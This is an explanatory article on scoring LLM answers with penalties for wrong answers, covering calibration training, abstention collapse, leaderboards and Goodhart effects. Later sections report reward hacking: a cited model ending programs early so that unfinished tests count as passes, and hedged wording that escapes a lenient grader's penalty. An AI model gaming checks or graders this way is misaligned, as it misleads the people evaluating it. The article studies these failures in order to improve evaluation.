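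| | Answered, rule in prompt | Score | Answered, external threshold | Right when answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 7% | 0.05 | 46% | 71% | 0.18 |
| t = 0.75 | 9% | 0.03 | 17% | 82% | 0.05 |
| t = 0.9 | 8% | −0.05 | 4% | 89% | 0.01 |

The external rule clearly did better at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference could be due to chance. When Moon compared the two methods with each answering the same share of questions, the external rule was not clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. Its gain at 0.5 therefore came mostly from answering more questions when the threshold allowed it. There was a lot of room for improvement, since a perfect selector, releasing every right answer and no wrong ones, would have scored about 0.47 at every threshold.

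The setup was also favorable, because the labeled questions used for the correction came from the same two datasets as the test questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the rule released 29% of the answers and scored below zero, about 0.28 points per question worse than the prompt.

Suppose a raw value of 0.9 corresponds to 80% accuracy on ordinary trivia but only 60% on PopQA's more obscure questions. A correction fitted on the ordinary trivia converts 0.9 to 80% for both, so at λ = 3 the program gives PopQA answers that lose 0.6 points on average. Fitting on harder questions and applying the result to easier ones does little or no harm, because the program at worst withholds some answers worth giving. A rule calibrated on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but it still beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

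The correction doesn't need many labeled questions if they resemble the ones the model will face. For the released OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the score was −0.89 with the raw numbers. Correcting them raised the score to −0.04 with 100 labeled questions, +0.02 with 200, and +0.04 with 2,540.

### Rewarding an honest number

A developer can also train the model to report better confidence. Let q be the confidence report, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging forecasts, is the squared gap (q − y)². As a reward it becomes −(q − y)². If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

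$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)\,q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is q = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average if it reports 60%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. If the loss were the gap between q and y without squaring, the model would lose 0.48 on average by reporting 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%, so it would do best to exaggerate its confidence. A scoring rule is called proper if the true probability is the best report.

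Honest confidence reports aren't enough, though. If a model has probability p of being right and reports p, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), or −0.21 when p is 30%. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, its reward is 0. Che and colleagues prove that on every question the model gets right less than half the time, the Brier score alone rewards it for becoming less accurate and honestly reporting the decline.

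Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoided this by adding a point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

$$y-(q-y)^2 .$$

If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward with the Brier score is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Some other proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic score, an honestly reported answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns an expected total of about −0.31, which is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and reported with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a suitably bounded proper rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

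RLCR's reward is closely related to penalized scoring. Imagine drawing a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, releasing the answer if q is above t, and giving 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. This is the scaled ternary reward that Terven and colleagues used. The average over all thresholds is

$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = qy-\frac{q^2}{2},$$

and doubling it gives exactly RLCR's reward. So RLCR trains a model for all thresholds at once, without putting any of them in the prompt. Moon mentions the general result, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores.

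### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. In a separate run, they trained it on mathematics.

The table gives two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets for the models trained on HotpotQA.

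| | HotpotQA, error | Ranking | Mathematics, error | Ranking | Other datasets, error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Models trained with RLCR were almost as accurate as those trained with the right-or-wrong reward, scoring 62.1% compared with 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% compared with 72.9% in mathematics. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

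An external threshold requires a good ranking score as well as a low calibration error. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can only release all of its answers or none. Moon had a similar problem when training OLMo 3 to state corrected probabilities by imitation. In two of three runs, the model reported 29% for about 99% of its answers. RLCR ranked answers well on HotpotQA, but in mathematics the separate classifier, a second model trained to predict which answers were right, ranked them much better.

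RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 on other datasets is also large for an external threshold, because when the model overstates its confidence, the threshold lets through answers that lose points on average. On such datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers tended to add up to more than 100%.

### Keeping abstention out of training

Che and colleagues recommend confidence reports for a different reason, to prevent the collapse into answering nothing. If the model must answer every question and report a confidence, every attempt produces a reward signal. When a model reports 0% on a question it gets right 90% of the time, training pushes it strongly to raise the report, however long it has been reporting 0%.

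They multiply the point for a correct answer by a weight α. A small increase in p then changes the expected reward at a rate of

$$\alpha-1+2q .$$

With α = 0, which leaves only the Brier score, this is negative whenever q is below one half. With α = 1, as in RLCR, it is positive except at q = 0, where right and wrong answers both earn 0. A model that is always wrong and reports 0% therefore has no incentive to improve. Any α above 1 provides one. RLCR's accuracy kept up with ordinary training, so the missing incentive evidently did little harm there, but it could matter on questions that a model almost never gets right.

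Che and colleagues used a weight of 2 with the same models and mix of easy and hard questions that had produced the collapse. At λ = 4.5, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% across three runs, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

Training must reward honest confidence reports across the whole range. When researchers removed the Brier reward for reports below the answering threshold in a simulation, the learned confidence moved to the threshold, and scores were no better and sometimes worse.

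The confidence scores in these experiments came from a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, rather than from the model's own statements. Che and colleagues say that confidence reports in words remain untested in their setup, and there is some reason to expect them to behave differently.

### What stated confidence measures

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, in a prompt that did not mention abstention. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". If stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness, it should predict this choice only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

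Stated confidence predicted a model's later choice of whether to answer much better than it predicted correctness. Across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, its ranking score was typically 0.13 higher for the choice than for correctness when models rated their confidence on a scale of labeled categories, and 0.20 higher when they gave a number. For the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters, the typical difference was 0.02. These letter probabilities also predicted correctness better, with ranking scores of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

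Stated confidence may predict a model's choices well simply because the model commits whenever that confidence is high enough, even if that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the letter probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to include a readiness to commit that carries little extra information about whether the answer is right. An external threshold on stated confidence will partly reproduce the model's own inclination to answer, which the developer wanted to replace.

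This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models often answered when their stated confidence called for abstaining, because Kumaran measured only the order of the confidence ratings. A model that answers at 30% confidence and abstains at 20% follows that order perfectly but still breaks a rule that requires 91% confidence to answer.

Letter probabilities aren't always a practical substitute. Developers who use a closed model often can't see them, and a model that reasons at length has usually settled on an answer before writing it down. In tests by Damani and colleagues, the probability of the written answer was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA. Its ranking score of 0.72 was slightly better than RLCR's, though, so correcting the probability on labeled questions could make it useful. Kumaran's models also hadn't had RLCR-style training, which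 might make stated confidence match correctness more closely.

### A threshold against trained abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B in the style of RLCR and applied the answering threshold for each penalty to its stated confidence. They compared this model with their five models trained with the ternary reward, each scored at its own penalty.

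| λ | Threshold | RLCR: correct | RLCR: abstains | RLCR: score | Ternary reward: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7% | 0.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 5.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 13.2% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 13.3% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 54.7% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The threshold performed about as well as the other method at low penalties but much worse at λ = 10. In theory the two should perform equally well, because a model with perfectly calibrated confidence and the same answers would make the same decisions under both.

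Part of that gap comes from a small calibration error that affected many answers. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% withheld another 41% of the answers, but about 92% of those were right, so they were worth giving even at λ = 10. If the researchers had kept the threshold at 83%, the RLCR model would have scored about 0.23, closing a third of the gap. They used the model's stated confidence without adjustment, so correcting it on separate labeled questions might have recovered some of the lost score.

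The Brier score does little to prevent such errors. Reporting 90% for an answer with a 92% chance of being right raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, but at λ = 10 the program then withholds an answer that would earn 0.12 points on average. A developer who knows that wrong answers will be penalized heavily may do better to train for that penalty, if the training doesn't collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues add that direct training can also shape the model's reasoning, including when it stops searching for a solution. But their approach needed five trained models to cover five penalties, while the threshold needed only one.

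### Asking several models, or asking again

A developer with several such models can use them in a cascade. The most cautious model gets the question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the next most cautious model, and the process stops at the first answer. The table shows the cascade's results on MATH as each model is added. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy of the answers that each additional model contributed.

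| Last model asked | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Average queries | New answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 1.00 | 96% |
| λ = 5 | 82.6% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 1.34 | 88% |
| λ = 2 | 86.7% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 1.46 | 83% |
| λ = 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 | 75% |
| λ = 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 | 32% |

The penalty determines where the cascade should stop. The final model turns nearly all the remaining abstentions into answers, but two thirds of those answers are wrong, so it lowers the score at any penalty above about 0.5. At λ = 5, the cascade should end after the second model.

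Stopping there scores 0.558 per question, but the λ = 5 model alone scores 0.557. At λ = 1, four models in sequence do hardly better than the λ = 1 model alone. The cascade is more useful for getting many correct answers with few queries. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts by the λ = 0 model gave 91.05% correct, only about one point more than the cascade, and used ten times as many queries. On the logic puzzles, the cascade reached 88.1% correct with an average of 2.2 queries. These query counts don't account for training five models.

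A model's stated confidence can improve such votes. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from their RLCR model and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than counting votes equally or picking the single most confident answer.

A developer can also ask the same model a question again whenever it abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues allowed their λ = 1 puzzle model up to 64 attempts. Its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. These changes raise the score from 0.75 to 0.86 at λ = 1, but would lower it from 0.48 to 0.23 at λ = 10.

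Asking a model again and again until it answers gradually undoes the caution it learned in training. A model that declines a question nine times out of ten will decline it 64 times in a row only about once in 850 tries. Majority voting avoids this if "I don't know" counts as a vote. With this method, the same model's correct answers rose only from 77.5% to 79.5%, but it kept abstaining at about its usual rate.

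## How does scoring that ranks models differ from scoring that trains them?

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong, and leaves 45 unanswered. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, A scores 50 − 50λ and B scores 45 − 10λ, so B ranks higher whenever λ is above 0.125. The usual penalty on five-option exam questions is 0.25, which would put B first.

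The exact penalty hardly matters for ranking these two finished models, since B leads at both λ = 1 and λ = 9, but it matters a lot for training. On a question that a model gets right 70% of the time, answering gains 0.4 points on average at λ = 1 and loses 2 points at λ = 9, so the model learns to answer under the first penalty and to abstain under the second.

A ranking changes models only through their developers, who may respond to the scores by releasing a different version, changing a training method or rewriting the instructions that precede every conversation. Developers make few such choices, and they also consider cost, speed and customers' complaints. When scores are used for training, a program adjusts the model's parameters at every step, based only on the reward. In the logic-puzzle experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues, 300 training steps required scoring more than 600,000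 replies.

In a ranking, the penalty λ should express how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right one does. In training, it also sets the size of the parameter updates. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves a ranking unchanged but makes plain training updates ten times smaller. He and colleagues could therefore scale down their rewards to steady the training without moving the answering threshold.

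The best penalty for training a model may differ from the actual harm of an error. In the logic puzzles, the copy trained with λ = 10 scored higher when tested at λ = 20 than the copy trained with λ = 20, which had stopped answering. A developer whose users lose 20 points from each error would have done better to train with 10 and test with 20.

### Penalized rankings in use

The best-known penalized ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer. Models must answer from memory, without searching.

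The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which equals 100 times the penalized score with λ = 1. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. As Jackson and colleagues summarize it, this instruction doesn't mention the 50% threshold that λ = 1 implies, so the model has to guess how confident it should be before answering.

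The table shows four of the 36 models in the first ranking. Some of the values, including all those at λ = 3, can be calculated from the published accuracy and error figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

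Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for first on accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus leads at λ = 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku leads at λ = 3 even though it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as any of the others. With more than two models, the choice of λ can determine which one ranks first.

At λ = 3, all four score lower than a program that never answers. Even at λ = 1, such a program would have placed fourth of 36, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They add that models rarely abstain that much in practice, because the two that answered least attempted 42% and 65% of the questions.

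Scores have risen a lot since then. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more since 2025 than the rise in scores shows.

The leading models reached their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, a figure Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Together with its score of 54, this implies that Carbon got about 59% of all the questions right and only 5% wrong. Fable would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about half a point.

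A ranking that penalizes wrong answers can also show progress that accuracy alone doesn't. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the original test with 13 points and was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4. That works out to about 53% right and 40% wrong. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 33 points with 55% right, so about 22% were wrong. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, while errors fell by nearly half. We can't tell whether Google made this change because of the ranking.

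Anthropic publishes a similar measure in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of one card, describes the measure as correct answers minus incorrect ones on three sets of factual questions, answered without web search. Kalai and colleagues say the 50% confidence threshold that this scoring implies is arguably better than the usual threshold of zero, but not right for every use.

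In a recent card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. If it gave 100 extra answers and 48 were right, its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) would fall by 4 points, and the two versions would look almost the same. With a penalty of λ = 3 per wrong answer, the same change would lower the score by 108 points, while on accuracy alone it would raise the score by 48.

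### What the headline index pays for

Many readers see only Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version in use in late November 2026 gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, but doesn't include the penalized score.

These weights imply an error penalty, but one that varies from model to model. If a model gets a share c of the questions right and a share w wrong, the two parts add

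$$0.10\,c+0.05\left(1-\frac{w}{1-c}\right)$$

to its index. With h = w/(1−c) for the hallucination rate, we can compare the loss from turning an abstention into a wrong answer with the gain from turning it into a right one. As long as that gain is positive, the ratio is

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{2(1-c)-h}.$$

A model with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate faces a penalty of 0.7, so it should answer when it is more than 41% sure. A model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate faces a penalty of 2, so it should answer when it is more than 67% sure.

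If a knowledgeable model seldom abstains, the formula can lower its score for answering more questions correctly. In rounded figures, Fable 5.1 answered 680 of every 1,000 questions correctly and 220 incorrectly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 100. Its hallucination rate is therefore 220/320, or 68.8%. If it had correctly answered ten of the questions it declined, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point, but its hallucination rate would also rise, to 220/310, or 71.0%. It would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for hallucination. The net loss is tiny and depends on rounding, but a ranking shouldn't penalize a model for knowing more. The penalized score doesn't have this fault, because its denominator is always the full set of questions.

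The hallucination rate is also the only part of the index that explicitly gives models credit for declining to answer. In the index's largest test of office work (15% of the total weight), a model can abandon an impossible task, but the prompt warns it not to do so "to escape difficulty". That instruction is reasonable for an office assistant, but it means a developer trying to raise a model's index score has more to gain by making the model persistent than by making it cautious.

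These goals can diverge, as they did in an earlier version of the index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 reached first place with 61 points, although its hallucination rate had climbed to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. Kalai and colleagues feared this kind of result when they argued that a separate test of hallucination would be outnumbered by other tests.

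### Which technique would a developer choose?

Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalized rankings would encourage developers to adopt a method that catches false answers. The model answers a question twice, independently, and gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know". Made-up answers tend to vary between attempts, so the method catches some of them.

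They applied the check to the four frontier models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions described earlier. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention any scoring rule. The number of wrong answers can be calculated from the scores at λ = 0 and λ = 1. The last column gives the penalty above which the check improves the score.

| | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Check pays above λ = |
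|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.30 |

A developer who cares about accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but a penalty of just over half a point would reverse each decision.

When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score at λ = 1, 3 and 9. At λ = 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stated rules consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. At λ = 0, however, the prompt forbids abstaining, so the researchers used a different technique, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The slight rise in scores there is evidence that a second attempt helps, but it doesn't show that the check raises scores under every rule.

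Scoring with a penalty would have favored the check even if the prompt hadn't stated the penalty. At λ = 1, the check raised GPT-5's score by 0.23 when the prompt didn't mention the rule and by 0.12 when it did. Grok 4's score rose by 0.19 and 0.04, respectively. The check helped less when the rule was stated because stating it had already made the models more cautious. Stating the rule matters more when testing whether one model can adapt to several penalties.

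The scores also don't account for the extra work of the check, which needs two answers and a comparison for each question. A developer might still reject it for that reason. The experiment measured which choice a ranking would reward, but no developer had to make that choice.

### Four ways a score can come apart from its purpose

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when authorities use them to control an economy. A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure stops tracking what it stood for because people or programs optimize it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that produce such effects, all of which can arise in penalized scoring.

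The simplest, which they call regressional, is that selecting the highest score also selects for luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will on average be about two points too high. Training also rewards luck, since a correct guess is rewarded as much as a correctly recalled answer. But unlucky guesses push the model the other way, so much of this luck averages out over many attempts.

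An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when optimization pushes a measure outside the range in which it was informative. Among models that answer most questions, a lower hallucination rate usually means fewer false statements with little loss of usefulness. But a model that never answers has a rate of zero and is useless. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 4%, but since it isn't among the top three, it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Its choices about when to answer may still reflect good judgement, but the rate alone can't show whether they do, so any ranking that uses it should also report accuracy or coverage.

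A measure can also correlate with a quality while having other causes. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures causal. A good penalized score suggests that a model can distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones, but a model can get the same score if how often it abstains happens to suit the penalty. OLMo 2 32B did well at λ = 3 in Moon's tests for this reason. A developer could get the same result by adding a line to the prompt that makes the model abstain more, without improving its ability to judge its own answers.

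The adversarial kind needs someone with their own aims, such as a developer who wants to lead a ranking. The developer can work out from the published penalty how sure the model should be before it answers. Suppose a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and it estimates them perfectly. One version answers when it is more than 50% sure, and another when it is more than 90% sure.

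| | Correct | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers above 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Answers above 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Both versions contain the same knowledge. A developer competing at λ = 1 will release the first, and a hospital that trusts the ranking will get a model that loses three quarters of a point per question by the hospital's own standards. The developer has not cheated, and the ranking is correct for λ = 1, but the hospital is wrong to read it as a measure of general reliability.

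### Words that please the grader

The other adversarial way to raise a score is to exploit the grader. Short factual answers can differ in wording, so another language model usually grades them. AA-Omniscience uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. This grader classifies replies as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

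A partly correct answer, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8, scores zero. A deliberately vague answer therefore can't earn a higher penalized score than an abstention.

A hedged guess is more of a problem. Imagine that a model replies that it isn't certain but that the value may be 24.8. If the value is right, the grader will probably mark the reply as correct. If it is wrong, the grader may treat the hedge as an abstention. Suppose it does so for a share e of the wrong answers. The expected score from such a reply is

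$$p-(1-p)(1-e)\lambda ,$$

so the effective penalty is only (1−e)λ. If the grader forgives half of the wrong answers at λ = 3, the penalty shrinks to 1.5 and the answering threshold drops from 75% to 60%. Moon's results make this plausible, because the grader there counted many evasive replies as abstentions. Kalai and colleagues mention a related weakness, that model graders sometimes accept long answers to mathematical problems that are wrong.

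A lenient grader is more dangerous in training than in ranking, even when the same grader and the same λ are used for both. In a ranking, a developer would have to discover which wording the grader penalizes less and decide to use it. Training can produce that wording without any intent by the developer or the model. If some sampled wrong replies happen to contain it, they score better than the other wrong replies, and the training program makes the wording more probable.

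### What happens as optimization gets stronger

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a proxy fails as a model is optimized harder against it. At the time, developers mostly trained models with a reward model, a second model that had learned to predict which replies people would prefer. Asking people repeatedly would have been expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a policy against the smaller models.

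The score from the imitation kept rising while the score from the stand-in for human judgement rose at first and then fell. When the researchers sampled n replies and kept the best, this second score roughly followed

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula reaches its peak at d = α/(2β), after which further optimization makes the replies worse. Larger reward models could withstand more optimization. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, and a KL anchor didn't measurably improve the true score that a policy reached for a given amount of drift.

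The same divergence roughly indicates how much more strongly training optimizes for a score than selection does. Keeping the best of n samples produces a divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 2.3 for 27 samples and only about 10 for 60,000. A developer choosing among finished versions is limited in much the same way, while reinforcement learning can keep changing the policy for as long as training lasts.

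Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaced the learned reward with an automatic check, at least in mathematics and programming, but these checks are still proxies. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to end a program before all the tests had run, which the checker counted as a pass. For penalized scoring, the checks are most reliable when answers have one form, as in the logic puzzles, and least reliable for factual questions, where hallucination matters most and a language model usually does the grading.

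### What schools learned about coached scores

Human exams have long had the same problem. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Test scores were one of his examples.

Daniel Koretz, who has studied school testing for decades, uses the term "score inflation" for a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in learning. Teachers can cause it without cheating, by spending more time on topics the test usually covers or by coaching pupils in features of the questions that have little to do with the subject.

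Koretz and co-workers (1991) studied an American school district that had replaced its mathematics test. Third-graders' scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test came in, and recovered within a few years as teachers got used to it. When the researchers then gave the old test again, pupils did about as badly on it as earlier pupils had done on the new test in its first year. Much of what looked like mathematical knowledge was familiarity with the test in use.

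Artificial Analysis can make a similar comparison because it publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. If developers had trained on the published questions, models should do better on those. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the published questions. This is good evidence against widespread training on them.

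Both sets use λ = 1, so a developer who tuned a model's caution to that penalty would raise both scores equally, and comparing the scores would not reveal the tuning. Artificial Analysis would have to change the penalty to detect it, much as Koretz changed the test.

Coaching in the scoring rule isn't always harmful. A candidate who learns to guess after ruling out one option gains marks without learning any medicine, but her score may then measure her knowledge better because she no longer loses marks by being too cautious. If every developer set the threshold correctly for λ = 1, a ranking at λ = 1 would likewise compare models by their knowledge and their ability to recognize their own mistakes. Unlike the candidate, a model may keep applying the same threshold in every later conversation.

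### Is a model that stops answering a Goodhart effect?

A model trained with a penalty for wrong answers can learn to answer nothing. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) find that such a model would have earned a higher score, under the same penalty, by answering only the easy questions. Training therefore failed to find the best policy. If that score is exactly what the developer wants, the collapse is not a Goodhart effect, though it may look like one, because the measure and the goal are the same.

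Kalai and colleagues don't accept that a single score can capture exactly what a developer wants, and they describe the value of a reply as subjective and dependent on context. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much, so any penalty above zero fits that ranking. A single λ also penalizes all errors equally, regardless of how much harm each one does.

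Stating the scoring rule in the prompt partly closes this gap. A user who writes that an error loses three points has told the model how much an error matters, so a model that maximizes the score is doing what the user asked. Kalai and colleagues claim only that equating score and value is more reasonable when the prompt gives the threshold than when it doesn't. Users hardly ever give one, so the gap remains in ordinary use.

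The two positions are compatible because they describe different problems. Suppose the developer knew exactly how much harm each error does and set λ to match. A model trained with that λ could still collapse because of how training updates its parameters, which is an optimization failure. Goodhart effects concern a mismatch between the score and its purpose, as when a model trained perfectly for λ = 1 guesses too often for a user who needs λ = 9.

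Group normalization falls between these cases. When answers are rare, it makes training behave as if λ were 1, whatever value the developer chose. The intended score may be right and the optimizer may work well, but the program optimizes a different score from the one the developer wrote down.

Monitoring can produce a true Goodhart effect even if the collapse itself isn't one. A developer who watches the average reward is using it as a sign that the model is becoming more useful. But the average also rises towards zero as the model stops answering and becomes less useful.

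### Can a score used in training still serve as a test?

Developers need some tests that resemble a model's training to tell whether the training worked. They usually keep the test questions separate from the training questions, but this can easily go wrong, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows. In the first version, Anthropic reported results on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and stated that the model had trained only on the public training questions. Anthropic then corrected the card to say that the model had trained on questions from both public sets, and replaced the results with scores on a semi-private set that the model hadn't trained on.

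Separate questions aren't always enough for models that can search the web. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after an improved detection system flagged unintended solutions. The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a system of several agents, Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran 11 flagged problems, and the system still answered 8 of them correctly. The effect on the scores was small, but finding that out required checking individual solutions.

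New test questions can reveal whether a model has memorized answers. But if training and testing use the same penalty, wording and grader, a habit that suits all three will look like good judgement. A model trained with a penalty of λ = 1 should therefore also be tested with other stated penalties and unfamiliar wording. A second grader, or a person checking a sample of replies, can reveal whether the model has learned phrases that only the first grader fails to penalize.

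Selecting a model requires the same care as training one. A developer who uses a set of questions to pick the best of several versions should report the winner's score on a fresh set, because picking the highest score favors versions that got lucky on the first set.

Test designers have little time to prepare all this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to be challenging for years, and that frontier models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year. Once models get nearly every question right, there are few errors left to penalize. Changing λ takes less work than writing thousands of new questions, but it doesn't make the questions harder.

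A bad score is still informative when the scoring rule has been used as a training reward. If a model has trained for thousands of steps at λ = 1 and still scores below zero on new questions at λ = 1, coaching cannot explain the result. A good score is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how much of the test the developer could have anticipated.
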